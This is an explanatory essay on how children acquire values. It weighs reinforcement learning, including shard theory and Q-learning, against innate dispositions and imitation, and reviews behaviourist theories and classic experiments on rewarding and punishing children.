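# What shapes children's values: reinforcement, innate dispositions or imitation

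## The question, and what shard theory says about a child's rewards

Most children come to care, to some degree, about honesty, fairness and the welfare of other people. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how this happens. Some stress rewards and punishments, others innate dispositions, and others imitation of the people nearby. Few scholars now think that any one of these is the whole explanation, and the dispute is about how much each contributes and how they fit together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its article on moral development, contrasts the behaviourists of the twentieth century, who thought that conditioning could explain every moral tendency, with today's nativists, who believe in an evolved moral sense but also think that culture helps to elaborate it.

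A three-year-old girl hands her toy to a boy she has just met. Perhaps her father praised her for sharing last week, which made her more likely to do it again. Perhaps she enjoys seeing the boy pleased, and nobody had to teach her to. She may be copying her mother, whom she saw share food with a neighbour. Or she may think the rule is that children in this room share, and would protest if another child broke it. These causes can also combine. She may copy her mother the first time, share again because she enjoyed the boy's smile, and come to think that sharing is simply what one does. Because the act looks the same in every case, a researcher has to change the circumstances to separate the causes, for instance by withholding the praise or leaving the child alone in the room.

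### Terms

Reinforcement is a change that makes a behaviour or thought more likely to recur because reward followed it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning that adjusts behaviour according to the reward received. Computer scientists have given it an exact form. In one standard version, Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

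new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. α sets the speed of learning, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. If s is "a boy is looking at my toy" and a is "hand it over", a better-than-expected result raises the estimate and makes sharing more likely next time. The reward function, which the formula does not specify, determines which situations or thoughts produce the reward r.

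Self-supervised learning needs no reward. The learner predicts what comes next, compares the prediction with what actually comes, and corrects itself. This is how a child who has heard a story many times can supply the next word. Imitation means doing something because one has seen another person do it. Internalization means coming to follow a standard for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. The girl with the toy has internalized sharing if she would also leave half the biscuits for a boy who will never find out who left them.

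### External and internal reward

The word "reward" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An external reward is something another person gives or withholds, such as praise, sweets or a scolding. An internal reward is a signal in the learner's brain that drives reinforcement, whatever sets it off.

The rewards adults give a child can differ from what the child's brain registers as rewarding. Suppose a teacher praises a shy boy in front of the class for lending his pencil. He hates the attention and keeps his pencils to himself from then on, because his brain registered the praise as something closer to a punishment. A child's brain can also register a reward that nobody gave, as when she finishes a puzzle alone in her room and is delighted. Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward system with a view to AI safety, writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that cheese is not itself a reward,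 but eating it will set off reward signals in the brain of a hungry mouse. He adds that a thought can be enough to set them off. Someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, with nobody else in the room.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make the same correction to the usual textbook picture of RL, which places the source of reward in the outside world. They argue that this picture is seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's own body contains the "critic" that turns events into reward signals, so all rewards are internal. They separate this from psychologists' distinction between extrinsic motivation, doing something for the sake of an outcome, and intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable. An intrinsically motivated child still receives internal reward. Her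 enjoyment is not necessarily a learned reward, like a sound that a dog comes to find rewarding because it has often come before a treat. Singh and colleagues cite a large body of data showing that play and curiosity do not depend on earlier pairing with food or other bodily needs, and conclude that evolution built in the reward for them.

If children share even though nobody has ever given them anything for it, that counts against external reward as an explanation, but not against internal reward. However, for anything a child does, one can suppose an internal signal that rewarded it, so the internal explanation is testable only if the reward function is specified in advance. No one has a complete one. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, list the origin of an animal's reward function among the open challenges for reinforcement learning as a model of natural behaviour.

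### What "innate" can mean

The meaning of "innate" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* covers several attempts to define the word, all with shortcomings, and a proposal to drop it from science. Three meanings matter for the question of children's values.

An **inborn value** is a concern or preference that a child has without learning it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* concludes from research on infants that human morality builds on innate preferences for prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that benefit others. It adds that such a preference is not yet a full moral judgment.

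An **inborn reward function** is more indirect. The child is born without any concern for other people and has to learn it, but its brain produces reward when, say, a face nearby smiles. A simulation by Singh and colleagues illustrates how evolution might arrive at such a rule. Their artificial agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best of those based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, although drinking itself earned no fitness. So selection can favour a built-in reward for something that is only indirectly useful. The simulation does not show whether selection has done this in humans for other people's happiness.

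An **inborn learning bias** makes some things easier to learn than others. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses such biases, along with emotional learning mechanisms that let people pick up their culture's values quickly. On this view, people are born with a tendency to absorb values but get the values themselves from their society. A nativist of this kind can agree with much of what a defender of imitation believes.

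### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published an account of human values that relies heavily on the inborn reward function. Both work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. They turned to human development because it is the only process they know of that reliably produces beings who care about each other, at least some of the time. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes values as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

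Shard theory rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out largely random, so a child has to learn most of what it will later do. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and builds a model of the world by correcting its errors. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by fairly simple, genetically specified circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope softened the first assumption slightly, saying that genes give each region of the cortex a starting structure, but one that holds little information about behaviour. A few responses are innate, such as the heartbeat and probably the flinch from pain.

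Pope and Turner's most controversial conclusion, which they draw from the random cortex, is that the genome has no direct access to a person's values. Each child has to learn the concept of a friend, or of cheating, and no two children will store it in the same neurons. The genes therefore cannot contain a circuit that detects the thought "I am cheating" and penalises it. They can contain one that responds to sugar on the tongue or to a simple pattern on the retina, because the nerves involved run to predictable places. Turner answers the objection that the concept of a person might still end up in roughly the same spot in everyone by pointing to people born blind, whose brains organise themselves quite differently but who still care about others. Turner has since become less confident, raising the estimated chance that the genome does have access to several interesting kinds of thought from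 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024, after work on artificial networks had shown a way to steer what is learned into chosen regions.

The main example is a baby and a pouch of apple juice. It runs as follows.

1. The genes specify a circuit that produces reward when there is sugar on the taste buds and the body is hungry.
2. The baby happens to pick up a pouch and sip. Reward follows, and the brain strengthens whatever computations led up to it.
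3. The result is a reflex: if a pouch is in the middle of the visual field, move the arm towards it. The baby cannot yet act on juice that is out of sight.
4. Meanwhile prediction has given the baby a rough model of the room. One day, with the juice behind her, she happens to turn round. The old reflex takes over, she drinks, and the brain now also reinforces turning round when the model places juice behind her.
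5. Many such episodes knit the reflexes together into a "juice shard". As the baby learns to plan, this shard favours plans that end in juice. Other shards, perhaps one for a friendly adult, favour other plans. Pope and Turner describe the competition between them as bidding.

In shard theory, reinforcement strengthens the baby's concern with juice, because the computations that led to the reward involved the idea of juice and not the idea of a reward signal. An adult who has kept that concern would turn down an electrode that stimulated the sugar circuit directly, since it would mean drinking less juice. If the same holds for morals, a child whose father smiles when she tells the truth could come to care about telling the truth, which would be a route to internalization. Byrnes is less sure that such concerns last without further reward, and thinks the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops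 predicting reward. If so, honesty that lasts for years when no one is watching would need some internal reward to sustain it.

Pope and Turner suggest that concern for other people develops from a crude inborn smile detector connected to a reward circuit, and an inborn tendency to look at things with large eyes. When someone helps a lost child find its parents and the child smiles, the brain reinforces the decisions that led to the smile. After enough of these episodes, the person cares about children. The resulting shard is strongest in situations like those that formed it, which were mostly face to face. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin a pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

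The explanation is neat, but it comes after the fact. Pope and Turner call the story of the baby, including the smile detector, speculation, and say they leave out hedges only for brevity. In a note on a similar example about friendship, they say they expect the real reinforcing events to be different. Embarrassment is harder for them to explain. A person who sends a drunken text message and regrets it the next day seems to receive some sort of inner penalty. No gene can have evolved to respond to text messages, and Pope and Turner admit that they do not really understand how the brain works out the penalty. This is a serious gap in explaining children's values, since shame and guilt are among the most likely ways children come to adopt a standard. They also set aside imitation and the absorption of culture, though they grant that people learn values from both. *Shard Theory*, a shorter overview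 by a researcher in the same circle, adds that the theory does not explain well how people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, and allows that such gaps might refute the theory.

How the theory defines "value" affects how far it can be tested on children. In the ordinary sense, a value is a lasting concern that guides choices. Pope and Turner use the word for any context-dependent influence on decisions, so wanting a doughnut counts, though they prefer to speak of a "doughnut shard". Evidence that reinforcement creates a taste for doughnuts is weak evidence that it creates a concern for justice.

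Another question is how much the "simple circuits" may include. On AXRP, Pope described rats that had learned to avoid a device because it sprayed very salty water into their mouths. When experimenters injected them with a substance that mimics severe lack of salt, the rats went straight to the device, although their experience of it had only been unpleasant. Pope's explanation is that genes can tag whatever the animal has learned to associate with salt and make it attractive when the body needs salt. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this no longer sounds like a reward strengthening the behaviour that came before it. Pope saw no great difference. But if genes can do this for salt, they might do something similar for people, which would make an inborn reward function harder to distinguish from an inborn value.

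Byrnes goes further in that direction. The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) keeps the idea of a largely random cortex but adds a suite of inborn social drives that give rise to compassion, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice. Byrnes then tries to work out how such drives could become linked to concepts that each person has to learn. One drive, which Byrnes calls "Sympathy Reward", is pleasure when a friend seems pleased and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. Even this drive does not lead directly to kindness, because a child who feels bad at the sight of a crying friend can either comfort the friend or look away.

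### What each account leads one to expect

Hardly anyone defends the strong versions of these accounts, but they are useful because they differ in ways that researchers can observe. A table comparing them needs separate columns for external and internal reward.

| | External reward | Internal reward | Inborn values | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants whom nobody has trained | No helping, no preference for helpful people | Little at first, then growing concern in situations where the infant has found reward | An early preference for helpful people, in every society | Nothing until the infant has watched others help |
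| Copying that earns nothing | Fades, unless adults rewarded copying earlier | Continues if matching or pleasing the other person feels good | Children copy kind acts more readily than unkind ones | Continues, even when the act is pointless |
| Paying a child to help | More helping while the pay lasts, then a return to the old level | Depends on what the pay makes the child think and feel | Little effect, as the child would help anyway | Less effect than the payer's own conduct |
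| Brothers and sisters | Alike if their parents reward them alike, adopted or not | Different if their reward functions or experiences differ | Alike in whatever all humans share; beyond that, more alike the more genes they share | Alike if they copy the same parents, less so if they copy different friends |

The column for internal reward is the vaguest because it depends on a reward function that nobody has fully described. Shard theory fills in some of it. Pope and Turner infer that babies have no recognisable values, because values have to attach to a model of the world that a newborn lacks. A firm preference for helpful strangers would therefore be hard for them to explain in the first weeks of life, but much easier at ten months, when an infant has seen thousands of smiles. Copying without reward counts against external reward, but an inborn learning bias towards copying would explain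 it as well as a strong imitation account would.

### Two meanings of "how much"

The row on brothers and sisters also shows that asking how much reward, inborn dispositions and imitation each contribute can mean asking either what causes a trait in everyone who has it or what causes the differences between people.

The reason children have a value can be different from the reason some have more of it than others. Suppose every school in a town rewards sharing in the same way, and no child there would share without the reward. Reward is then the reason the children share, but it explains none of the difference between the most and least generous children, because all of them were rewarded in the same way. That difference might be largely genetic. Now suppose all children are born with the same delight in a smile, but some grow up among cheerful people and others among grim ones. None of them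 would be kind without the inborn delight, but the differences in their kindness all come from experience. Heritability, which twin studies estimate, is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It would be zero in the second case, and high in the town if the differences there were largely genetic.

Shard theory is mainly a claim about what causes values in everyone. Critics object that many traits and attitudes are substantially heritable. Pope accepts this and told AXRP that the sensible first guess for almost any trait is half genes and half environment. Pope thinks genes produce differences between people mostly by adjusting the reward function. A child whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up fond of sweets, and one whose circuits respond strongly to awe may be more drawn to religion. A heritability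 of one half is therefore compatible with shard theory, but equally compatible with inborn values that vary from child to child.

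## Behaviourist theories of conscience, and why psychologists gave them up

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, many American psychologists thought that parents gave children their values by rewarding and punishing them. They drew the idea from behaviourism, which explained behaviour as the result of conditioning, including past rewards and punishments. *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (Maccoby, 1992) describes the behaviourists' view of the family, in which parents decided what a child should learn and used rewards and punishments to teach it. To behaviourists, honesty was a habit like any other, and a child could lose it if other people stopped reinforcing it.

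### How conditioning was supposed to produce a conscience

John B. Watson made the word "behaviourism" famous in a 1913 article. Staddon recounts in *Behaviorism* that Watson wanted psychologists to predict and control behaviour and to stop relying on people's reports about their own minds. Watson contributed to the theory of conscience the idea that emotions can be conditioned. In 1920 Watson and Rosalie Rayner showed a white rat to a baby of about eleven months, known as Albert, and struck a steel bar with a hammer behind his head when he touched it. After seven pairings of rat and noise, Albert cried and crawled away when he saw the rat alone. He also shrank from a rabbit and a fur coat. One baby is weak evidence, but if a noise could make Albert afraid of a rat, a scolding might make an older child afraid of stealing.

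Albert's fear came from classical conditioning, in which a neutral event comes to trigger a response because it has regularly preceded something that already triggered it. B. F. Skinner worked mainly on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often it recurs. On Skinner's account, a girl hands in a lost purse because people have thanked her for similar acts or punished her for keeping things. Any pang she feels at the idea of keeping it arises because past punishment has made the first steps towards such an act unpleasant, and doing something else brings relief. Skinner would not have called the pang a conscience that directs her. Chazan (1979), in *The Conscience in Psychological Theory and Therapy*, objects that this account leaves no standard by which a society could be wrong to train its children to betray their parents. The moral objection is serious, but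 it doesn't show that children learn in some other way.

O. Hobart Mowrer combined the two kinds of conditioning, and Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, based a theory of crime on classical conditioning. Between them they offered the fullest behaviourist explanation of why a child might resist stealing when alone. Raine, in *Classical conditioning, arousal, and crime*, illustrates Eysenck's theory with a small boy who takes a biscuit. His mother scolds him, and he is upset. After several such episodes, the sight of the biscuit tin, or even the thought of taking a biscuit, makes him uneasy. Eysenck held that many such conditioned emotions, acquired in different situations, together make up what people call conscience.

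In Mowrer's theory, the unease turns into restraint because it subsides when the boy draws back his hand, and the relief reinforces drawing back. Even when he is alone in the house, he feels uneasy as he reaches for the tin, because his fear has become attached to the tin, the movement of his arm and the thought of the biscuit. He pulls back and feels better. His own unease now maintains a process that began with external punishment, so he holds back even though nobody has rewarded or punished him that day.

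Under the Q-learning formula, the fear can last after the scoldings stop, because a learner corrects its estimate for an action only after taking that action. Suppose the scoldings have brought the boy's estimate for taking a biscuit down to −5, while leaving the tin alone stands at 0. He leaves it alone, so he never finds out that a theft in an empty house would go unpunished, and his estimate stays at −5. If he did steal a biscuit worth 2 to him and nothing else followed, then with α at 0.2 the new estimate would be 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 2 = −3.6, and after a few more thefts he would no longer be reluctant. Byrnes's doubt about whether a concern can outlast its rewards therefore applies less to prohibitions than to kindness, since a child can keep a prohibition for years without testing it, but every kind act that brings no reward of any sort lowers the estimate for the next one.

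Mowrer's theory also makes the timing of punishment important. If the mother catches the boy as he reaches, he comes to fear reaching, but if she finds the crumbs an hour later, he comes to fear having stolen, and he may feel guilty after each theft and keep stealing. Justin Aronfreed tested this prediction in laboratory studies of punishment and developed it into a theory of internalization in *Conduct and Conscience*, first published in 1968. Aronfreed thought that anxiety can also attach to a child's intentions and to the words adults use to explain what was wrong, which the child can recall when no adult is present. Self-criticism relieves the anxiety because a parent's reproach has often marked the end of a punishment, and the child can now supply the reproach alone. Making amends is a separate response with its own history of reinforcement. In a thesis on children's reactions to wrongdoing,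 DePalma found support for treating the two as separate responses rather than as signs of a single conscience.

All these theories rely heavily on fear. They offer much less explanation of the anger a child feels when someone bullies her friend, or her satisfaction at having told the truth even though it left her worse off.

### Tests in classrooms and homes

The most extensive study of children's honesty in this period also challenged the belief in a general conscience. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal when they seemed unlikely to get caught. In one test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' examination papers, had the pupils mark their own work with the answers in front of them, and then used the copies to identify what each pupil had altered. Other tests let children report their own results in athletic contests,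 or gave them a chance to keep some coins. In an earlier trial by May with 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, Time magazine reported, 3% cheated even while teachers watched them closely.

A child's honesty in one situation did little to predict their honesty in another. The correlation between any two situations was only about 0.20, according to *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, so one test accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between children on another. *Moral Development*, an encyclopedia article by Lawrence Kohlberg, summarises the other results. Most children cheated a moderate amount, and they cheated more when it was easy and safe. Some classrooms cheated a great deal, while others that were apparently similar cheated very little. Children's scores on tests of moral knowledge hardly predicted what they did.

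These results count against Eysenck's idea that a child scolded over biscuits comes to feel uneasy about wrongdoing in general. They are less of a problem for conditioning itself. If teachers have punished a boy for copying but nobody has ever caught him keeping the change, he should be honest in class and dishonest in the shop. Shard theory predicts the same, because a shard is most active in situations like those that formed it. But the results do not favour either theory over other explanations, since many of the honest children may only have been cautious or followed their classmates.

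The figure of 0.20 also makes children look less consistent than they are, because a single test is a poor measure of anyone. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the reliability of a total over k tests is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If the average correlation between tests is 0.20, a combined score has a reliability of 0.71 with ten tests and 0.83 with twenty. A child can thus have a fairly stable tendency to be honest even though any one act is hard to predict. *Moral Character* cites a study in which college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Their averages in the two halves of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. These were young adults describing themselves, so part of the consistency may come from their self-image. Kohlberg accepts that children differ somewhat in general honesty, but attributes the differences mostly to intelligence,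 attention and the ability to wait for a larger reward, which are useful to anyone who thinks before acting.

Eysenck's theory that conscience is conditioned fear implies that people who condition poorly should behave worse. To test this, researchers played a neutral tone, followed it with a loud noise or an electric shock, and measured how much the tone alone later made people sweat. Raine reports that in 12 of 14 studies reviewed in 1978, psychopaths, criminals or delinquents conditioned less well than comparison groups, and that six later studies at least partly supported this finding. Most of these people already had a record of antisocial behaviour, so the studies do not establish whether the poor conditioning or the behaviour came first. Eysenck also expected extraverts to condition poorly, but The Open University's *Evidence for Eysenck's theory* notes the criticism that there is little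 evidence for this.

A study of 101 schoolboys by Raine and a colleague is more informative. Among boys from higher social classes, the antisocial ones conditioned poorly, as the simple theory implies, but among boys from lower social classes, the antisocial ones conditioned well. Eysenck had predicted this kind of reversal because a child who learns quickly in a family of thieves will learn to be a thief. Raine admits that social class is a crude stand-in for a criminal home. Researchers in Mauritius found a similar reversal using measurements taken before the behaviour. They recorded how strongly 1,795 three-year-olds reacted to sounds, and teachers rated 1,213 of them at eleven. However, reacting to a sound is not the same as conditioning. If the pattern is real, the same scolding affects children differently because their nervous systems register it differently, and what they learn from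 it depends on the people around them.

Robert Sears, Eleanor Maccoby and Harry Levin looked directly for the effects of upbringing in a study of nearly 400 families, published in 1957. They wanted to restate ideas from psychoanalysis, behaviourism's main rival, in terms of reward and punishment. In long interviews, mothers described how they handled aggression, dependence, weaning and toilet training, and the researchers assessed the children's personalities separately. Maccoby later wrote that they found so few connections between the two sets of data that they published almost nothing relating them. Their book mainly described how mothers said they raised their children. Kohlberg reviewed this and later work and found no direct relationship between how much parents punished and how guilty their children felt.

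G. R. Patterson's group avoided the weaknesses of interviews by recording what parents and aggressive boys did from moment to moment. The group expected the parents to be rewarding the aggression, but Maccoby reports that parents of aggressive boys did not reinforce aggression more often than other parents did. They punished somewhat more, and their punishment worked less well.

Together these studies weaken the claim that differences in external reward at home explain why some children are more moral than others. They do not show that children would be equally honest without it, since nearly every parent may scold a child for stealing. The interviews also could not measure internal reward. Maccoby, too, says the weak results did not disprove the theories. Other discoveries did more to persuade psychologists to abandon the theories.

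### Reasons for the decline

Jean Piaget and later Kohlberg asked children to explain their moral judgments. Young children judged an act mainly by the damage it did, and older ones by the motive behind it. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) places this change between about ten and twelve. In a study by Kohlberg and two colleagues, children heard about a boy who watched his baby brother carefully while their mother was out, but whose mother spanked him when she came back. Most four-year-olds said the boy was bad because he got punished. By seven, most said he was good even though he had been punished. Both groups heard about the same punishment, so the older children must have judged the boy by some other standard. Kohlberg also found that boys in Taiwan, Yucatan, Turkey and the United States moved through types of reasoning in a similar order, from avoiding punishment towards concern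 for approval and law, though the most abstract types did not appear in village groups.

This is good evidence against the idea that children simply absorb a list of acts their own parents have rewarded or punished. Even children of permissive parents went through a period when they defined bad acts by punishment. A behaviourist could reply that adults praise older children for talking about intentions, but would then have to explain why the order was so similar in such different places. The evidence does not count against the idea that children learn from internal rewards. A seven-year-old who understands that the boy meant well may feel sorry for him when a four-year-old does not, and can learn from that feeling. Kohlberg thought reinforcement could explain short-term obedience, and found it inadequate mainly for explaining how moral judgment develops.

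What children say about morality is also only loosely related to what they do. Kohlberg reports that 11% of college students who reasoned from moral principles cheated in an experiment, compared with half of those who reasoned conventionally. This relationship did not appear in younger children.

Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* attacked behaviourism from outside the study of morals. Skinner had used the same principles to explain language as he used to explain a rat's lever-pressing. Chomsky argued that these principles were precise in the laboratory but empty when applied to speech. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner could say that some feature of the painting controlled the response. If the person instead said "It clashes with the wallpaper", Skinner could name a different feature, but only after hearing the remark. Skinner treated reinforcement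 just as loosely, suggesting that reaching readers over centuries might reinforce an author's writing.

Studies of children's speech further supported the attack. Around 1970, Roger Brown and colleagues found that parents mostly corrected their children for saying untrue things and let bad grammar pass, and remarked that such children grow up to speak grammatically but not especially truthfully. This is strong evidence that external reward does not explain how children learn grammar. The evidence does not carry over neatly to morals, because parents do react to lying and hitting. Chomsky's complaint about vagueness applies to any account that doesn't specify the reward function, though it does not refute explanations based on internal reward.

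Love for parents posed a different problem for behaviourists, many of whom thought a baby becomes fond of its mother because she comes with milk. In experiments published in 1958, Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire mother gave milk, the infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one and ran to it when frightened, so food clearly didn't explain their attachment. But nobody had to train them to find softness comforting, so the experiment is evidence for an inborn reward other than food. Shard theory and Byrnes's social drives both rely on rewards of that kind.

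Attachment researchers also reported that babies whose mothers responded promptly to crying later cried less, whereas simple reinforcement theory suggested that they would cry more. The behaviourist Jacob Gewirtz replied that a mother who answers a whimper at once may be reinforcing short whimpers and preventing long howls. This is a reasonable explanation, but the effect of her attention would then depend on details the original studies did not record.

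John Garcia challenged the assumption that animals can learn to connect any signal with any consequence equally well. In an experiment published in 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they drank. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill afterwards avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while those that had been shocked avoided the light and click but not the flavour. Garcia also showed that rats could connect a taste with an illness that came more than an hour later. These results show that inborn biases help determine what a reward or penalty teaches, but they do not refute learning by external or internal reward. If children have comparable biases, a scolding might teach them that hitting is wrong more readily than it teaches them that putting their elbows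 on the table is wrong, though experiments on rats cannot establish whether children have such biases.

Rats also learn things for which they get no reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let three groups of hungry rats explore a maze. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. Soon after the food appeared, the third group was making about as few wrong turns as the rats that had always been fed. They had evidently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to show it until there was food. Albert Bandura later made a similar distinction between what children learn by watching an adult and what they then do. The maze experiment refutes the claim that all learning requires external reward. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that all learning requires internal reward, unless exploring was itself rewarding. The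 result fits shard theory well, because Pope and Turner think that prediction builds the model of the world and reinforcement shapes what a person does with it.

### Replies from behaviourists, and what survives

Behaviourists had an answer to much of this. Midgley and Morris, in *Skinner's Behaviorism and the Nature-Nurture Dichotomy*, show that Skinner never regarded the newborn as a blank slate. He accepted inborn behaviour, an inborn capacity for conditioning, and inborn reinforcers, which are consequences that strengthen behaviour without prior learning. In his view, natural selection had produced these over many generations, just as reinforcement produces habits over a lifetime. Harlow's findings with the cloth mother and Garcia's with rats therefore do not in principle contradict Skinner's theory. On language, Kenneth MacCorquodale argued in 1970 that Chomsky had attributed other behaviourists'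 doctrines to Skinner, and that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis to investigate, not a finished explanation.

The first reply is correct, but it protects the theory by leaving out much of what we want to know. Midgley and Morris concede that Skinner did almost no research on the biological side. If researchers can always add to the list of inborn reinforcers, the list is as hard to test as an unspecified reward function. Paul Meehl had suggested a remedy in 1950. Once a consequence has strengthened one kind of behaviour, researchers should predict that it will strengthen others too. If smiles have taught a baby to share a toy, for example, they should also be able to teach it to turn its head or kick a mobile. A theory of internal reward can be tested in the same way.

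The methods of behaviour analysis, the field Skinner founded, are still used to teach children with developmental disabilities and in programmes that train parents. Staddon considers Skinner's experimental techniques among the most important developments in twentieth-century psychology, but he thinks the movement declined partly because Skinner was too quick to apply results from animal laboratories to parenthood, education and law.

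Reinforcement had a second career in computer science and neuroscience. The Q-learning formula can be rewritten so that the learner adds to its old estimate a fraction α of an error, the difference between what happened and what it expected. For the value V of a situation, the error is

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain dopamine-releasing brain cells in monkeys signal something very like δ. The cells fired when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once a light or sound reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the light or sound instead, and when the expected juice did not come, their activity dropped at the moment it was due. The older behaviourists had no such direct evidence of an internal signal that could drive learning.

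Modern reinforcement learning does not vindicate the behaviourists' theory of conscience. Its models include the learner's expectations, and many also include a map of its surroundings, while Watson tried to do without inner states and Skinner refused to treat them as causes. The formula also does not determine what produces the reward, r. For a thirsty monkey, juice is an obvious candidate. For a boy who leaves the biscuits alone, r might come from relief, from his mother's imagined approval or from pleasure at having kept a promise. Which of these it was would affect how he behaved once he was sure that she would never find out.

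## Experiments that reward or punish children

Parents reward and scold children for so many things at once that interviews could not isolate the effects. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide which children get a reward or punishment, then take it away and watch through a one-way mirror what each child does when alone. Most of these experiments date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and they used marbles, sweets and toys.

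### Where reward and punishment work

In a 1963 study by W. F. Fischer, nursery-school children could keep their marbles or give some to a child they did not know. Those who got bubble gum for each marble they gave learned to share faster than those who got only praise. Praise had a clearer effect in a 1978 experiment by J. Philippe Rushton and Goody Teachman. Schoolboys first watched an adult give away some of his winnings from a game. When a boy did the same, the adult either approved or told him this was silly. The boys the adult approved of gave more afterwards than the boys he disapproved of, and still did two weeks later.

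Any theory of reinforcement predicts these results. In the second study, though, the boys had just seen an adult give, so the praise was for behaviour that imitation had helped to start. Neither study could show whether the children had come to care more about the other child or had only learned what the adults wanted.

Experiments on punishment mostly used forbidden toys. Aronfreed and Arthur Reber published one in 1965 to test Mowrer's idea that a child scolded as he reaches will come to fear reaching. Over a series of trials, a boy chose between an attractive toy and a dull one. If he chose the attractive one, the experimenter told him off and said it was for older boys. The experimenter scolded some boys as they reached for the toy and others only after they had picked it up, then left each boy alone with a new pair of toys. Most of the boys scolded early left the attractive toy alone,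 while most of those scolded late picked it up.

Parke and Walters (1967), in *Some factors influencing the efficacy of punishment training for inducing response inhibition*, used a buzzer instead of a scolding to punish young schoolboys for touching toys. In their work and in a later experiment by Parke, a loud buzzer deterred boys better than a soft one, and an early buzzer better than a late one. Parke also explained to some boys that the toy might break. These boys touched the toys less, and the timing and loudness of the buzzer made much less difference.

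Mowrer's theory does not easily explain why giving children a reason has an effect, because a fear attached to the movement of an arm should not depend on an explanation. Aronfreed's theory explains it more easily, because he thought anxiety could attach to the words adults use. Whatever the mechanism, a boy who knows that the toy is fragile can apply the rule to other fragile things, while a boy who has only heard a buzzer has to guess why it sounded.

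A child punished with a buzzer may also guess that the rule holds only when someone is there to sound it. Toner, in *Punitive and non-punitive discipline and subsequent rule-following in young children*, compares such children with rats that get shocks for pressing a lever. The rats press less while the shocks continue, but once the shocks stop they often press more than they did before the training. A punished child may likewise learn to tell when punishment is likely and behave well only then.

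Children can learn the same restraint by watching others. In *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability*, boys of preschool and early school age saw films of other boys resisting forbidden toys. The viewers broke the rule less often than boys who had seen no film, both straight away and a week later.

### Mild and severe threats

Either a gentle or a frightening threat may keep a child away from a toy while the threat is in force, though the frightening one should work better if the child stays away out of fear of punishment. It is more interesting to compare what children think of the toy afterwards.

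Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, compared mild and severe threats with 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second-favourite toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild condition he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe condition he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart, and no child played with the forbidden toy in either.

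When the children ranked the toys again, 8 of the 22 liked the forbidden toy less after the mild threat, and none did after the severe one. After the severe threat, 14 liked it more. The threat may not have caused that rise, since the experimenter had drawn attention to the toy and the children had had time to tire of the others. To check, Aronson and Carlsmith tested 11 of the children in a session where the experimenter took the toy with him without making a threat. Seven liked it more afterwards and none liked it less, so the mild threat had lowered the toy's appeal even though it tended to rise otherwise.

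They explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts and will change one of them to get relief. A severe threat is reason enough for a child to leave an attractive toy alone. If the child has been told only that a man might be annoyed, the reason is weaker, and the child can supply a better one by deciding that the toy is less attractive. One weakness in the evidence is that the man who made the threats also ran the second ranking, so he knew which answer the theory predicted. Also, by the second session, 5 of the 11 children who had received the mild threat first still ranked the toy lower, compared with 2 of the 11 who had received the severe threat first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

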